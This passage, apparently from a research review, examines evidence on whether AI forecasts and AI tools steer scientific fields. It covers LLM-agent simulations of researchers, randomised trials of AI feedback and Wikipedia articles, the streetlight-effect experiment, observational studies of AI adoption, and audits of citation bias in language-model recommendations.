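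Jin and colleagues ran 61 simulations, with more than 40,000 simulated researchers, about 400,000 publication decisions and 1.2 million reviews. One language model, Qwen3-32B, played every researcher, reviewer and funder. The simulated researchers submitted real computer-science papers posted online between 2016 and 2025 instead of writing their own.

To measure diversity, Jin and colleagues used the normalized entropy of the choices made each year:

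H = −Σ p_d log p_d / log 53

Here p_d is the share of choices that went to direction d, and 53 is the number of directions. H is 1 if researchers spread evenly over all 53 and 0 if they all choose the same one. If a field has ten topics, and one has 55% of researchers while the other nine have 5% each, H is 0.73, with 10 replacing 53 in the formula.

The simulated worlds were dominated by different types of researcher. Exploiters stay close to their previous work, explorers make distant moves, and cautious explorers often move to nearby areas. Worlds with mostly cautious explorers had an entropy 0.11 higher than worlds with mostly exploiters, and ended with 8.5 more active directions on average.

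The gap between cautious worlds and worlds with many explorers was much smaller. Cautious worlds led by 0.156 on a ten-year total that can reach 9, or less than 0.02 a year. Worlds with many explorers were more diverse at first but lost this advantage as explorers left. Reviewers accepted 29.8% of explorers' papers, compared with 37.2% of cautious explorers' papers. By the tenth year, 41% of explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of the others.

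In three larger worlds, each with 5,000 researchers, about half the researchers had left by the tenth year and grant money was distributed much more unequally. But topic diversity stayed high, at 0.81 to 0.85, and every direction still had researchers. This is weak evidence that real fields would stay diverse under the same pressure, because the list of directions was fixed and the papers came from a real literature that thousands of people had already spread over many topics. Agents that had to invent their papers might have converged, as GPT-5's papers did in the simulation for *PreScience*.

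In *Science Utopia?*, the agents don't see a forecast of their own field in any reported condition. When they choose a direction, their instructions contain the available directions and their own expertise, strategy, resources and memory, but not the current share of each topic. The diversity results therefore don't show whether forecasts steer a field. Developers could test a forecasting tool before release by adding its forecasts to the instructions and comparing the results with and without them.

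The simulation includes a penalty that lowers the funding scores of applicants who have moved far from their earlier work, which resembles a gatekeeper relying on track records. A model that predicts project success from past publications might have a similar effect. But Jin and colleagues left the penalty at zero in every reported experiment.

### Whether simulated researchers react like real ones

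A simulation result can look like a discovery when it comes from the modellers' instructions. In *Science Utopia?*, the average review score stayed between 2.29 and 2.40 out of 5 for ten years, and 62% to 72% of scores lay between 2.0 and 2.5. Reviewers had been instructed to give more than 60% of papers a score in that range or lower, so the stability mostly shows that the model followed its instructions.

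Language models' responses also vary too little. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that simulated participants' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, although the simulations often reproduced the main effects of experiments. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives an example from a game in which players try to anticipate one another's numbers. Like people, the model favoured 33, 50 and 66, but it gave other answers much less often than people did.

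Simulated agents can match real researchers on average and still give the wrong relationship between a forecast and the field's response. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A hundred always work on topic A, and another hundred each join them if the share of researchers forecast to work on it exceeds a personal threshold. In the real field, these thresholds are spread evenly from 5% to 25%. Within that range, each extra percentage point in the forecast brings in five more researchers, which raises the topic's actual share by half a point. The only forecast that comes true is 15%.

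A modeller simulates the field with agents whose thresholds have the same average as the real ones but all lie between 14.5% and 15.5%. In the simulated field, three forecasts come true, 10%, 15% and 20%, but even a tiny error in the 15% forecast moves the field away from 15%.

| Published forecast | Share in the real field | Share in the simulated field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 13.5% | 10% |
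| 18% | 16.5% | 20% |

A developer who tested the tool on these agents would conclude that a 12% forecast has no steering effect, when in the real field it raises the share by 3.5 points. They would also overestimate the effect of an 18% forecast and might worry about a lock-in that would never happen in the real field.

Giving the agents different backgrounds may make their choices more varied. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), a single model simulated 1,000 scientists from four professional groups choosing between open questions in cancer immunology. The groups chose differently, and the molecular geneticists differed most from the senior investigators. But the experiment didn't compare the agents with real scientists, so the differences may reflect the model's stereotypes of each profession. Differences between groups also don't show that the agents vary enough within each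 group.

A simulation could also use several language models, but these have much in common. Tang and Yang found that research ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers in the same area. A simulation with five models would have more variety than one with a single model, but probably still too little.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review of studies, most of which found less variation among simulated people than among real ones. The review recommends that, when variation is too low, modellers claim only qualitative patterns for the group as a whole. By that standard, Chupilkin's experiments support the claim that visible counts concentrate the attention of such agents, but his figure of 45.55 points shouldn't go into a model of a human research field.

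### Comparisons with real communities

Few of these simulations have been tested against what a real community did. In *AI-Driven Automation Can Become the Foundation of Next-Era Science of Science Research*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2025) simulated a million scientists who formed teams, wrote abstracts and reviewed them. The paper compares the simulated citation patterns with those of real papers from 2010 and 2011. In both, papers from more ethnically diverse teams and from higher-ranked universities received more citations. Real papers whose authors came from more varied institutions also received more citations, but the simulation showed no statistically significant link.

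A match of this kind is only modest support, because the model behind the agents, Llama 3.1, was trained on text up to 2023 and could have absorbed the patterns it was supposed to reproduce. Chen and colleagues also point out that simulated scientists lack the informal discussions that influence real decisions, and that modellers have to decide how many simulated steps make up a year. The choice of time scale is a serious problem for forecasting, because a simulation can get the order of events right but every date wrong.

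Other simulations are meant to forecast individual papers. In *Academic Simulacra*, Choi, Kang and colleagues created about 2,686 agents from the earlier publications of real researchers. Agents representing the researchers who wrote 1,400 papers from 2024 discussed what to work on next. Their ideas were 74.5% more similar to the real papers than random earlier papers from the same conferences were.

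Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Each discussion produced about seven ideas, and only the closest one counted, while the random papers received an average score. The agents also had the names of each paper's authors in advance. *ResearchTown*, which simulates reading, writing and reviewing in a network of researchers and papers, is likewise meant to generate ideas that could inspire research. Neither simulation tested how researchers respond after reading the forecasts.

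*A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (Sui, Zhang and Lin, 2026) has the most thorough comparison with real data. Sui, Zhang and Lin trained a simulator on 1.1 million power engineering papers instead of writing rules or asking a language model to play researchers. The simulator represents the field as a network of about 204,000 concepts, such as methods and problems, and learns how the network changes over time.

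To teach the simulator how the field responds to interventions, Sui and colleagues used examples in which a burst of papers combined a method with a problem or object for the first time. They estimated each burst's effect by comparing the later growth of the concepts involved with that of five similar concepts that had no burst. For 186 bursts not used in training, the simulator's predicted effects on the method had a correlation of 0.557 with the real effects. It got the direction right 87% of the time for the third of bursts with the largest predicted effects and 55% of the time for the third with the smallest. It ranked the effects well but underestimated their size, so Sui and colleagues report only rankings and directions.

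One of their scenarios resembles what a self-fulfilling topic forecast might do. It moved a fifth of all mentions of methods to methods that were already growing, as if researchers were chasing the trend. In a version of the simulator without feedback, the number of methods that boomed and then collapsed was 190% higher after ten simulated years than it was without the change. In versions with feedback, the effect reversed when researchers chased growth only weakly. Herding can therefore make a field less stable, but only if researchers follow trends strongly enough, and nobody knows how strongly a published forecast would make them do so.

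A second scenario added machine-generated papers equal to half of the human output. In simulations that started from 2015 or 2019, the share of mentions going to the most popular 1% of concepts rose by 4.5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the version. This happened without anyone reading a forecast, so a developer who saw a field narrow after releasing a forecaster would have to rule out an increase in AI-written papers as the cause.

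Sui and colleagues also tried to estimate what happens when a funder enters a topic. The topics grew afterwards, but a placebo test showed the same apparent effect where the funder could not have caused it. Funders had evidently been choosing topics that were already growing, so the simulator gives no estimate of the effect of funding. Similarly, when topics grow after a forecaster picks them, the forecast may have caused the growth, or the forecaster may have picked topics that would have grown anyway. The simulator can't distinguish these possibilities because it has learned from bursts of papers and not from published forecasts.

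Duplicate records made up only 4.5% of the papers but accounted for 83% of the bursts that a naive search detected. Anyone looking for steering effects in publication data could easily mistake one paper indexed several times for a rush of new work.

The simulator also makes ordinary forecasts from data up to December 2025. It predicts that by 2030 power engineering will produce 3.6 times as much work on large language models as it did in 2025, and 2.2 times as much on quantum computing. It also lists combinations of methods and problems that no paper had yet tried. Sui and colleagues published these predictions in November 2026 and will score them against papers from 2026 and 2027. Most of the 2026 papers were written before engineers could read the predictions, but by 2027 some engineers may have tried the listed combinations, which could raise the score.

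## Randomised experiments on researchers and other people

Simulated researchers may not react to a forecast as real ones would, so experiments on people are better evidence. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives a treatment. The two groups are then alike on average, and any later difference between them estimates the treatment's effect. If the treatment were a published forecast, the group without it would stand in for y₀, the outcome if nobody reads the forecast, and the group with it would show R(ŷ).

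No published randomised trial appears to have tested how a forecast of a research field affects that field. In the closest trials, experimenters sent scientists AI-generated comments on their papers, added science articles to Wikipedia, showed groups of searchers what one option was worth, or told people that an AI system had predicted their choice.

### AI feedback on 31,000 papers

The largest of these trials tested feedback on papers that scientists had already written. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, collected papers posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, where scientists share work before a journal accepts it. They randomised the papers within each of 150 fields. For half of the papers, the authors received an email with a private link to a language model's comments, along with alternative titles and a grammar check. The other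 authors received nothing.

The emails went out in June and August 2024, one to five months after the papers appeared. By then, about a tenth of the papers already had a new version. Wang and colleagues left those papers out, which doesn't bias the comparison because the revisions came before any feedback. That left 31,020 papers and about 45,000 authors.

Within a month, authors posted 0.044 new versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. This is a 12.55% increase, but it amounts to only about 80 more revisions across 15,542 papers. These averages include authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. Authors in the feedback group also seemed to make slightly more substantive changes, for example on ethics or novelty, but about as many corrections to language and formatting. Wang and colleagues describe that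 comparison as exploratory.

They then followed the authors for a year and used a detection program to estimate how much of their later abstracts a language model had written. Among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI writing, the estimate averaged 15.0% for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for those who hadn't, a relative rise of 5.29%. Such detectors make many mistakes, especially on prose by non-native English speakers, but randomisation should spread those mistakes evenly across both groups.

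The control group received no email, so the trial can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of getting a message. A reminder that a draft has been online for three months may be enough to prompt some authors to revise it. Wang and colleagues reply that authors might have dismissed an email without comments as spam. They add that the substantive changes and the later use of AI tools suggest that authors engaged with the comments. The later use is weak evidence, because an email offering AI feedback advertises AI tools whatever the comments contain. The same ambiguity would matter for forecasts, because if any message about topic A makes researchers consider topic A, a wrong forecast would steer them as well as a right one.

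The effects were statistically significant only among less established authors and papers:

| Group | Rise in revisions | Rise in estimated AI writing over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% | 8.20% |
| Fewer references | 26.4% | 6.34% |
| Lower h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) | 20.2% | 6.98% |
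| Earlier career stage | 18.9% | 6.16% |

In the opposite groups, such as authors with a higher h-index, the estimates were small and could have been chance. This doesn't establish that the groups differ, because the same effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another. The main analysis doesn't directly test the difference. If the pattern is real, a forecast might steer newcomers and doctoral students, who are choosing topics for the first time, more than established researchers.

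The trial did not measure whether authors changed what they worked on. Wang and colleagues worry that researchers who rely on similar models will receive similar advice, making science more uniform. They did not test this, but they collected the participating authors' later papers, so someone could check whether those who received feedback moved closer together in subject.

In the topic A example, the forecast led to three extra papers for every 100 in the field. The emails led to only one extra revision for every 200 papers, and revising a paper takes far less work than changing its topic. One email is therefore unlikely to change what a field works on. A forecast that researchers and funders consult every week might, but we can't tell from this trial how the effects of repeated exposure add up.

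### New Wikipedia articles and the wording of later papers

A topic forecast concerns a whole field, so a trial of one would have to measure the whole field. Thompson and Hanley (2017) did this for Wikipedia articles in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, randomising topics instead of people. Chemistry PhD students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. Thompson and Hanley uploaded about half in January 2015 and kept the rest as a control group. The uploaded articles, or the pages that absorbed them, each drew more than 4,400 views a month.

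Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of each article with papers from 50 leading chemistry journals. The papers came from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it. The similarity score runs from 0% to 100% and gives more weight to rare words. Scientific vocabulary drifts over time, and the papers' similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.08 percentage points. Their similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.04 points. The difference of 0.12 points corresponds to about one in 830 of the meaningful words in a paper.

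The control articles give an estimate of where the literature would have gone anyway. A developer could get the same kind of estimate for topic forecasts by publishing a random half of them and withholding the rest. The published forecasts could still affect the withheld topics, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, but this is less likely among 43 narrow topics scattered over chemistry than among the 202 topics in *PreScience*.

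Thompson and Hanley also analysed each section of the papers separately, and found that the uploaded Wikipedia articles changed introductions, results and conclusions but had no significant effect on abstracts or methods sections. Scientists may not use Wikipedia to plan their experiments, or the trial may have been too short to detect a change in methods, since chemists usually settle their methods more than nine months before publication. The trial showed that the articles changed how chemists described their research, but did not determine whether they also changed the research itself.

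The distinction also matters for topic forecasts. If authors responded to a forecast that topic A will grow by using its vocabulary to describe experiments they had already planned, a program that sorts papers by their text would record growth in topic A. The forecast would look self-fulfilling, although nobody had changed what they study.

In the trial, papers referenced in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than papers referenced in the control articles, but with only 107 papers the difference could be due to chance. In one of the analyses, views of the Wikipedia article increased citations more for papers that already had many. If a tool that displays citation forecasts had a similar effect, it would add the most citations to papers it already rated highly, which would make its forecasts more accurate.

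A second round of the trial, with 45 econometrics articles, had too few readers to detect any effect. The chemistry articles had more than thirty times as many views. Someone who tested a forecaster in a small field with few users could likewise find no effect, and would learn little about a forecaster that everyone in a large field reads.

### How true information can narrow a search

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied whether information about one topic makes a community neglect others, which the Wikipedia trial doesn't address. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* uses a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and records of genetic research. The title refers to a person who searches for something under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

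In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. Everyone can see which projects the others pick and, after the first period, learns what each chosen project was worth. People who pick the same project all receive its full value, much as scientists can all build on a published result.

One of their numerical examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15. An unknown project is therefore worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average.

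If nobody knows anything about the projects, the five people each try a different one, because they lose nothing by spreading out. By the second period they know the value of all five projects and can all take the best one, which is worth 11.0 on average. In a second case, everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6.

| | First period | Second period | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
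| No information | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| One project known to be worth 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The information is true and free, and it leaves each person 2.6 worse off. Consider someone who is deciding whether to try an unknown project instead of the known one. She gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the first period. There is a 20% chance that the project turns out to be worth 15, which would earn her 9 more in the second period, so her average gain is 1.8. She does better by staying with the known project, and so does everyone else. In general, with M for the value of the known project, H for the highest value, p for its probability and E for the average value of an unknown project, people stay under the streetlight if

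M − E > p(H − M)

The left side is the cost of exploring and the right side is the explorer's own expected gain. But findings are public, so if she discovers the project worth 15, all five people can switch to it. The group's expected gain is therefore 5 × 1.8 = 9, nearly four times the cost. She would bear the whole cost but receive a fifth of the benefit. Nobody in the model makes a mistake, so more careful reasoning would not help.

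In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 students. Groups of five chose between five mountains, each of which hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. The groups played 720 rounds in all, for real money. Before some rounds, the experimenters revealed the gem in one mountain.

Revealing a ruby, the gem of middle value, reduced the share of the other mountains that a group explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, a revealed ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, because rubies paid reasonably well. A funder who tracked a field's steady output could therefore miss most of the damage. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond raised earnings by 44.5 percentage points of the maximum.

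Competition weakened the effect. In one version, a mountain paid nothing once more than three players had chosen it. Revealing a ruby then no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored about 20 points less and found fewer diamonds. When only one player could profit from a mountain, the information made no difference. Researchers compete to be first, but Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as the projects that reached the finding first. Science is therefore probably closer to the versions in which the effect appeared.

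Genetic records suggest that a moderately promising early lead can delay a discovery. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. That gene drew attention away from other candidates, and a scientist identified the real cause, ABCA1, only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were all weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

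Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases between 1980 and 2019. Those with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak candidates. A moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Early leads were not randomly assigned, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used a source of variation that is close to random. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to study them first, but whether those genes matter varies from disease to disease. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because it assumes that the overlap with mice affects later breakthroughs only through the early leads.

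These studies involved no AI, and the information was about an option's known value, whereas a forecast may be wrong. But a forecaster that learns from published papers has the most data on topics people have already studied. If it correctly forecasts that topic A will yield solid results, and nobody knows what topics B to E would yield, researchers face much the same choice as the players who saw the ruby. Better accuracy on topic A would not remove the problem, and Hoelzemann and colleagues expect that imprecise or biased data could make it worse.

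### Predictions about a person's own choice

In the experiments so far, people responded to the content of what they read, but *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* concerns people who know only that a prediction exists. In four studies with 1,305 participants, Naito and Shirado adapted a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both.

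The participants did not know the prediction, but they knew that the system had already made it and that they could no longer change what was in Box B. Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B. Anyone who took only Box B presumably did so because they saw their choice as a sign of what the system had predicted.

In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, which was three times as large, 42% to 45% did so with AI and 15% with a random generator. These choices reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on the system's supposed prediction. The "AI" did not predict anything, so the effect came entirely from people's beliefs about it. Participants in the second study had no information on its accuracy and guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time. In an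 exploratory analysis, Naito and Shirado found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so AI researchers may not be less susceptible.

Their third study moved the puzzle into everyday situations with no money at stake. In one, a job applicant has finished her interviews at one company, which has already decided whether to make an offer, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere. She must now accept or decline an interview at a second company, and declining can't affect the first company's decision. Across all the situations, participants gave up the extra option in 26.7% of cases when an AI system had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Predictions by human experts therefore influenced choices too. Forecasts by a panel of senior scientists might steer a field at least as much as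 AI forecasts, but a panel can't produce a forecast for every researcher every week.

Researchers can be in much the same position as the job applicant. Suppose a funder uses a model to score applicants by their expected success. An applicant who knows this may drop an unusual side project to look like someone the model would favour, even if she never sees her score. Keeping such scores secret would not prevent this, because people can respond to what they imagine their score to be. She has a stronger incentive than the participants, whose boxes were already full or empty, because the funder may run the model again on her new record.

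In the fourth study, participants made the choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. The system's fixed rule became more accurate as people adapted to it, and the gain came from the group for which it always predicted that people would take both boxes. Box B was empty in every round for this group, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had a good reason to switch, whether or not they trusted the system. Naito and Shirado call this pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it fits Biggs's definition. A gatekeeper's forecast can work in the same way. If a funder never pays for projects that a model rates poorly, applicants will stop proposing them, whatever they think of the model.

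### The experiment that is missing

None of these trials gave researchers an AI forecast of their own field and measured what the field did next, but each includes some parts of that experiment.

| Trial | Researchers as participants | AI output | Forecast | Response of a whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thompson and Hanley | Yes | No | No | Yes, in chemistry journals |
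| Hoelzemann and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, in groups of five |
| Naito and Shirado | No | In name only | Yes, of one's own choice | No |

Other experiments are related but don't fill the gap. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model, which made their stories more creative individually but less varied as a group. Chupilkin ran a randomised test of false popularity counts, but the readers were AI agents. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey in which scientists rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true hypotheses were. Some hypotheses were rephrased from the scientists' own papers and others were proposed by AI. The ratings don't show which ideas the scientists would pursue.

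Together, the trials make it plausible that AI predictions steer research. Scientists act slightly on AI output they didn't request, and public text can change how a whole literature is worded. True information about one option can narrow a group's search, and people adapt to predictions they have not seen. But nobody can combine these results into an estimate of R for a research field, because the trials measured different things in different people, from revisions of a paper to choices between boxes. The trials don't settle the direction of the effect either. In the gem experiment, the same information narrowed the search when players could share a find and had no effect when they couldn't. A forecast could therefore draw researchers together in a field where latecomers still earn credit, and do much less in one where only the first result counts.

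## Evidence from AI tools already in use

Many scientists already use AI, and their papers, reading and grant applications leave records that span whole fields and many years. These records cover far more people than any experiment and, unlike the simulations, involve real people. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so the scientists who adopted them may already have differed from their colleagues.

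### AI methods and the range of topics

The largest such study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

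To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a language model on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from AI journals and conferences. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers, and the model's labels mostly agreed with theirs (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect). The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. It missed any use of AI that didn't appear in the title or abstract.

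Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Some of this gap could come from how the study classified scientists. It counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific authors have more chances to publish one. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 30 papers would have a 20% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had not helped them. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so this explanation is less likely to account for all of it.

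To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper's meaning numerically, as Tang and Yang did for ideas. They then measured the diameter of the region covered by samples of AI papers and of other papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year on ten topics, and AI then makes possible another 100 papers on two of them. The AI papers cover fewer topics than the others, but the field still covers all ten. It would narrow only if researchers gave up work on the other eight to write the new papers, and the 4.63% figure doesn't measure that kind of shift.

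Hao and colleagues also looked at papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted how often those papers cite one another. This "follow-on engagement" was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for others. The papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than those that cited a non-AI paper. They conclude that AI research gathers around a few popular papers, and that the papers citing them engage little with one another and sometimes duplicate work.

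Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data was the most important factor in where AI papers clustered. A topic's popularity, the impact of its earlier papers and its priority for funders had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI on it, which counts against the idea that they were simply following fashion. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in experimental data and don't forecast what scientists will do. The narrower range of AI papers is therefore evidence that researchers move to topics where their tools work, which can happen without a forecast.

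### Broader reading by individuals

Language models may have the opposite effect on what scientists read. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which authors had begun writing with a language model, then compared changes in those authors' output with changes in the output of similar authors who hadn't. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The rise was largest for authors who were probably not native English speakers.

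Adopters' reference lists also changed. Compared with non-adopters, adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% less citation impact. The changes are small, but they run against the common worry that language models would lead everyone to cite the same famous papers.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, while Google's search did not change. In a second analysis, Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to arXiv to compare how reading changed among visitors from the two search engines. After the release, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often than the comparison with Google predicted, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. The visitors themselves may also have changed, since people keen on AI had a new reason to use Bing.

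Both studies can be right because they measured different uses of AI. Hao and colleagues mostly measured machine learning as a research method over four decades, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues measured chatbots as aids to writing and searching in their first year and a half. A geologist could use a neural network because her topic has plenty of satellite images, and then use a chatbot to find an overlooked book about it. Her topic would fit the narrower range that Hao and colleagues found, and her use of the book would fit the more varied reading that Kusumegi and colleagues found.

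The studies also measured different things, either the spread of topics across many papers or the kinds of works each author cites. Authors can cite a wider range of works while the spread of topics narrows. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly among ten topics and cite only the best-known papers. A few years later, 55 work on one topic and five on each of the others, but everyone cites a wider mix of books and recent papers.

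Researchers' reference lists may become more varied while also overlapping more with one another. If 100 researchers each replace a famous paper with a little-known one, their citations become younger and less prestigious. But if a chatbot suggested the same little-known paper to all of them, the field as a whole would be reading no more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age, format and citation counts of cited works, and these measures can't show such overlap.

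Neither study covers the most recent tools. Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before models began to reason at length and carry out long literature searches.

### Which papers language models recommend

Researchers have also tested the recommendations directly. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten papers from which the model had to recommend one. They then swapped venues, citation counts and author details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, but left the titles and abstracts unchanged.

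The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. It changed least often for the three strongest models, GPT-5.4 (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (24.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash (26.9%), and most often for the small model Llama 3.1 (63.2%). Some of these changes may be chance, because the models ran on their default settings, which can give different answers to the same question. But chance doesn't explain why high-ranking papers lost recommendations. They made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details, but 32.5% after the swap, so most of their advantage had come from the details and not from their content.

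Prestige alone did not always help a paper. When Jinadu and colleagues gave a middling paper an elite venue, famous authors and three to five times as many citations, the models chose such papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. There is therefore better evidence that prestige affects the strongest models' answers than that these models favour it.

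A researcher who checks the model's reasons for a recommendation may miss the effect of prestige. Strong instructions to ignore prestige cut the share of explanations that mentioned it from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

In that test the models chose from a list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested what models cite from memory. They took 1,746 papers from leading language-processing conferences in 2025, removed the sentences that contained citations, and asked six models to write replacements that cited the same number of real works. The bias towards famous papers depended on the purpose of the citation:

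- **Support.** When the sentence backed a claim, the models' choices had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. The ratio was about 3.6 for GPT-5.1.
- **Disagreement.** When the sentence contrasted the cited work with the new paper, the gap in citations was much smaller, and some models chose less-cited works than people did. But the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older, at the point where people cited their most recent sources.

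The models also contrasted the cited work with the new paper less often, in 10.7% to 17.2% of their sentences compared with 19% of the human sentences. Web search did little to change GPT-5.1's more favourable tone.

Liu and colleagues could find only 70.5% of GPT-5.1's suggested works in a database of publications, compared with 86.7% of the human authors' references. The unmatched suggestions may be invented or garbled. A model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so leaving them out probably makes its choices look more famous than they were.

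*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a wider audit of ten models, reports that the real works they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, while the median work in the four fields it covers had between 50 and 100. This comparison overstates the models' bias toward famous papers, because people also cite famous papers more than average ones. People's reference lists are not a neutral standard either. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) documents that people systematically cite works for reasons other than their topic. For example, Liu and colleagues found that 7% to 10% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, but at most 1.6% of the models' did. A researcher who relies on a model may therefore cite fewer collaborators and more famous papers.

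These tests seem to contradict Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that adopters cite slightly less famous work. One likely reason is that researchers don't accept everything a model suggests. Another is that Bing's chatbot searched the web, while the models in Liu and colleagues' main test relied on memory. Testing a model on its own therefore doesn't show how it affects the people who use it, and the two results can point in opposite directions.

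### Whether AI forecasts reach human forecasters

A forecast can influence only people who pay attention to it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that AI forecasts had influenced people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events and can see the community's combined forecast. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been resolved. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

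The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, averaging three forecasters with this correlation reduces error about as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2, independent ones. Consulting all three models would therefore be little better than consulting one.

Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured error. If one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but those people answered different questions. A fairer comparison would use human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

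To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The regression was

Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D

Here Δ is the change in the community's forecast between the end of October 2022 and February 2023. R is the distance from the community's earlier forecast to the true outcome, and D is the distance from that earlier forecast to the models' forecast. β₂ would be zero if people had moved towards the truth only because they learned more about the world, and positive if they had also moved towards the models.

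The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but movement towards the truth accounted for most of this. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the models' forecast was 20 points above the community's, the best estimate is that the community moved half a point towards it, but the data are compatible with anything from half a point away to a point and a half towards it.

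Spiro gives several reasons not to read this as proof that AI has no influence:

- The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. It would need about 500 questions to detect one reliably.
- Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to it.
- The community forecast is a median, which a few people who copy a chatbot hardly move.
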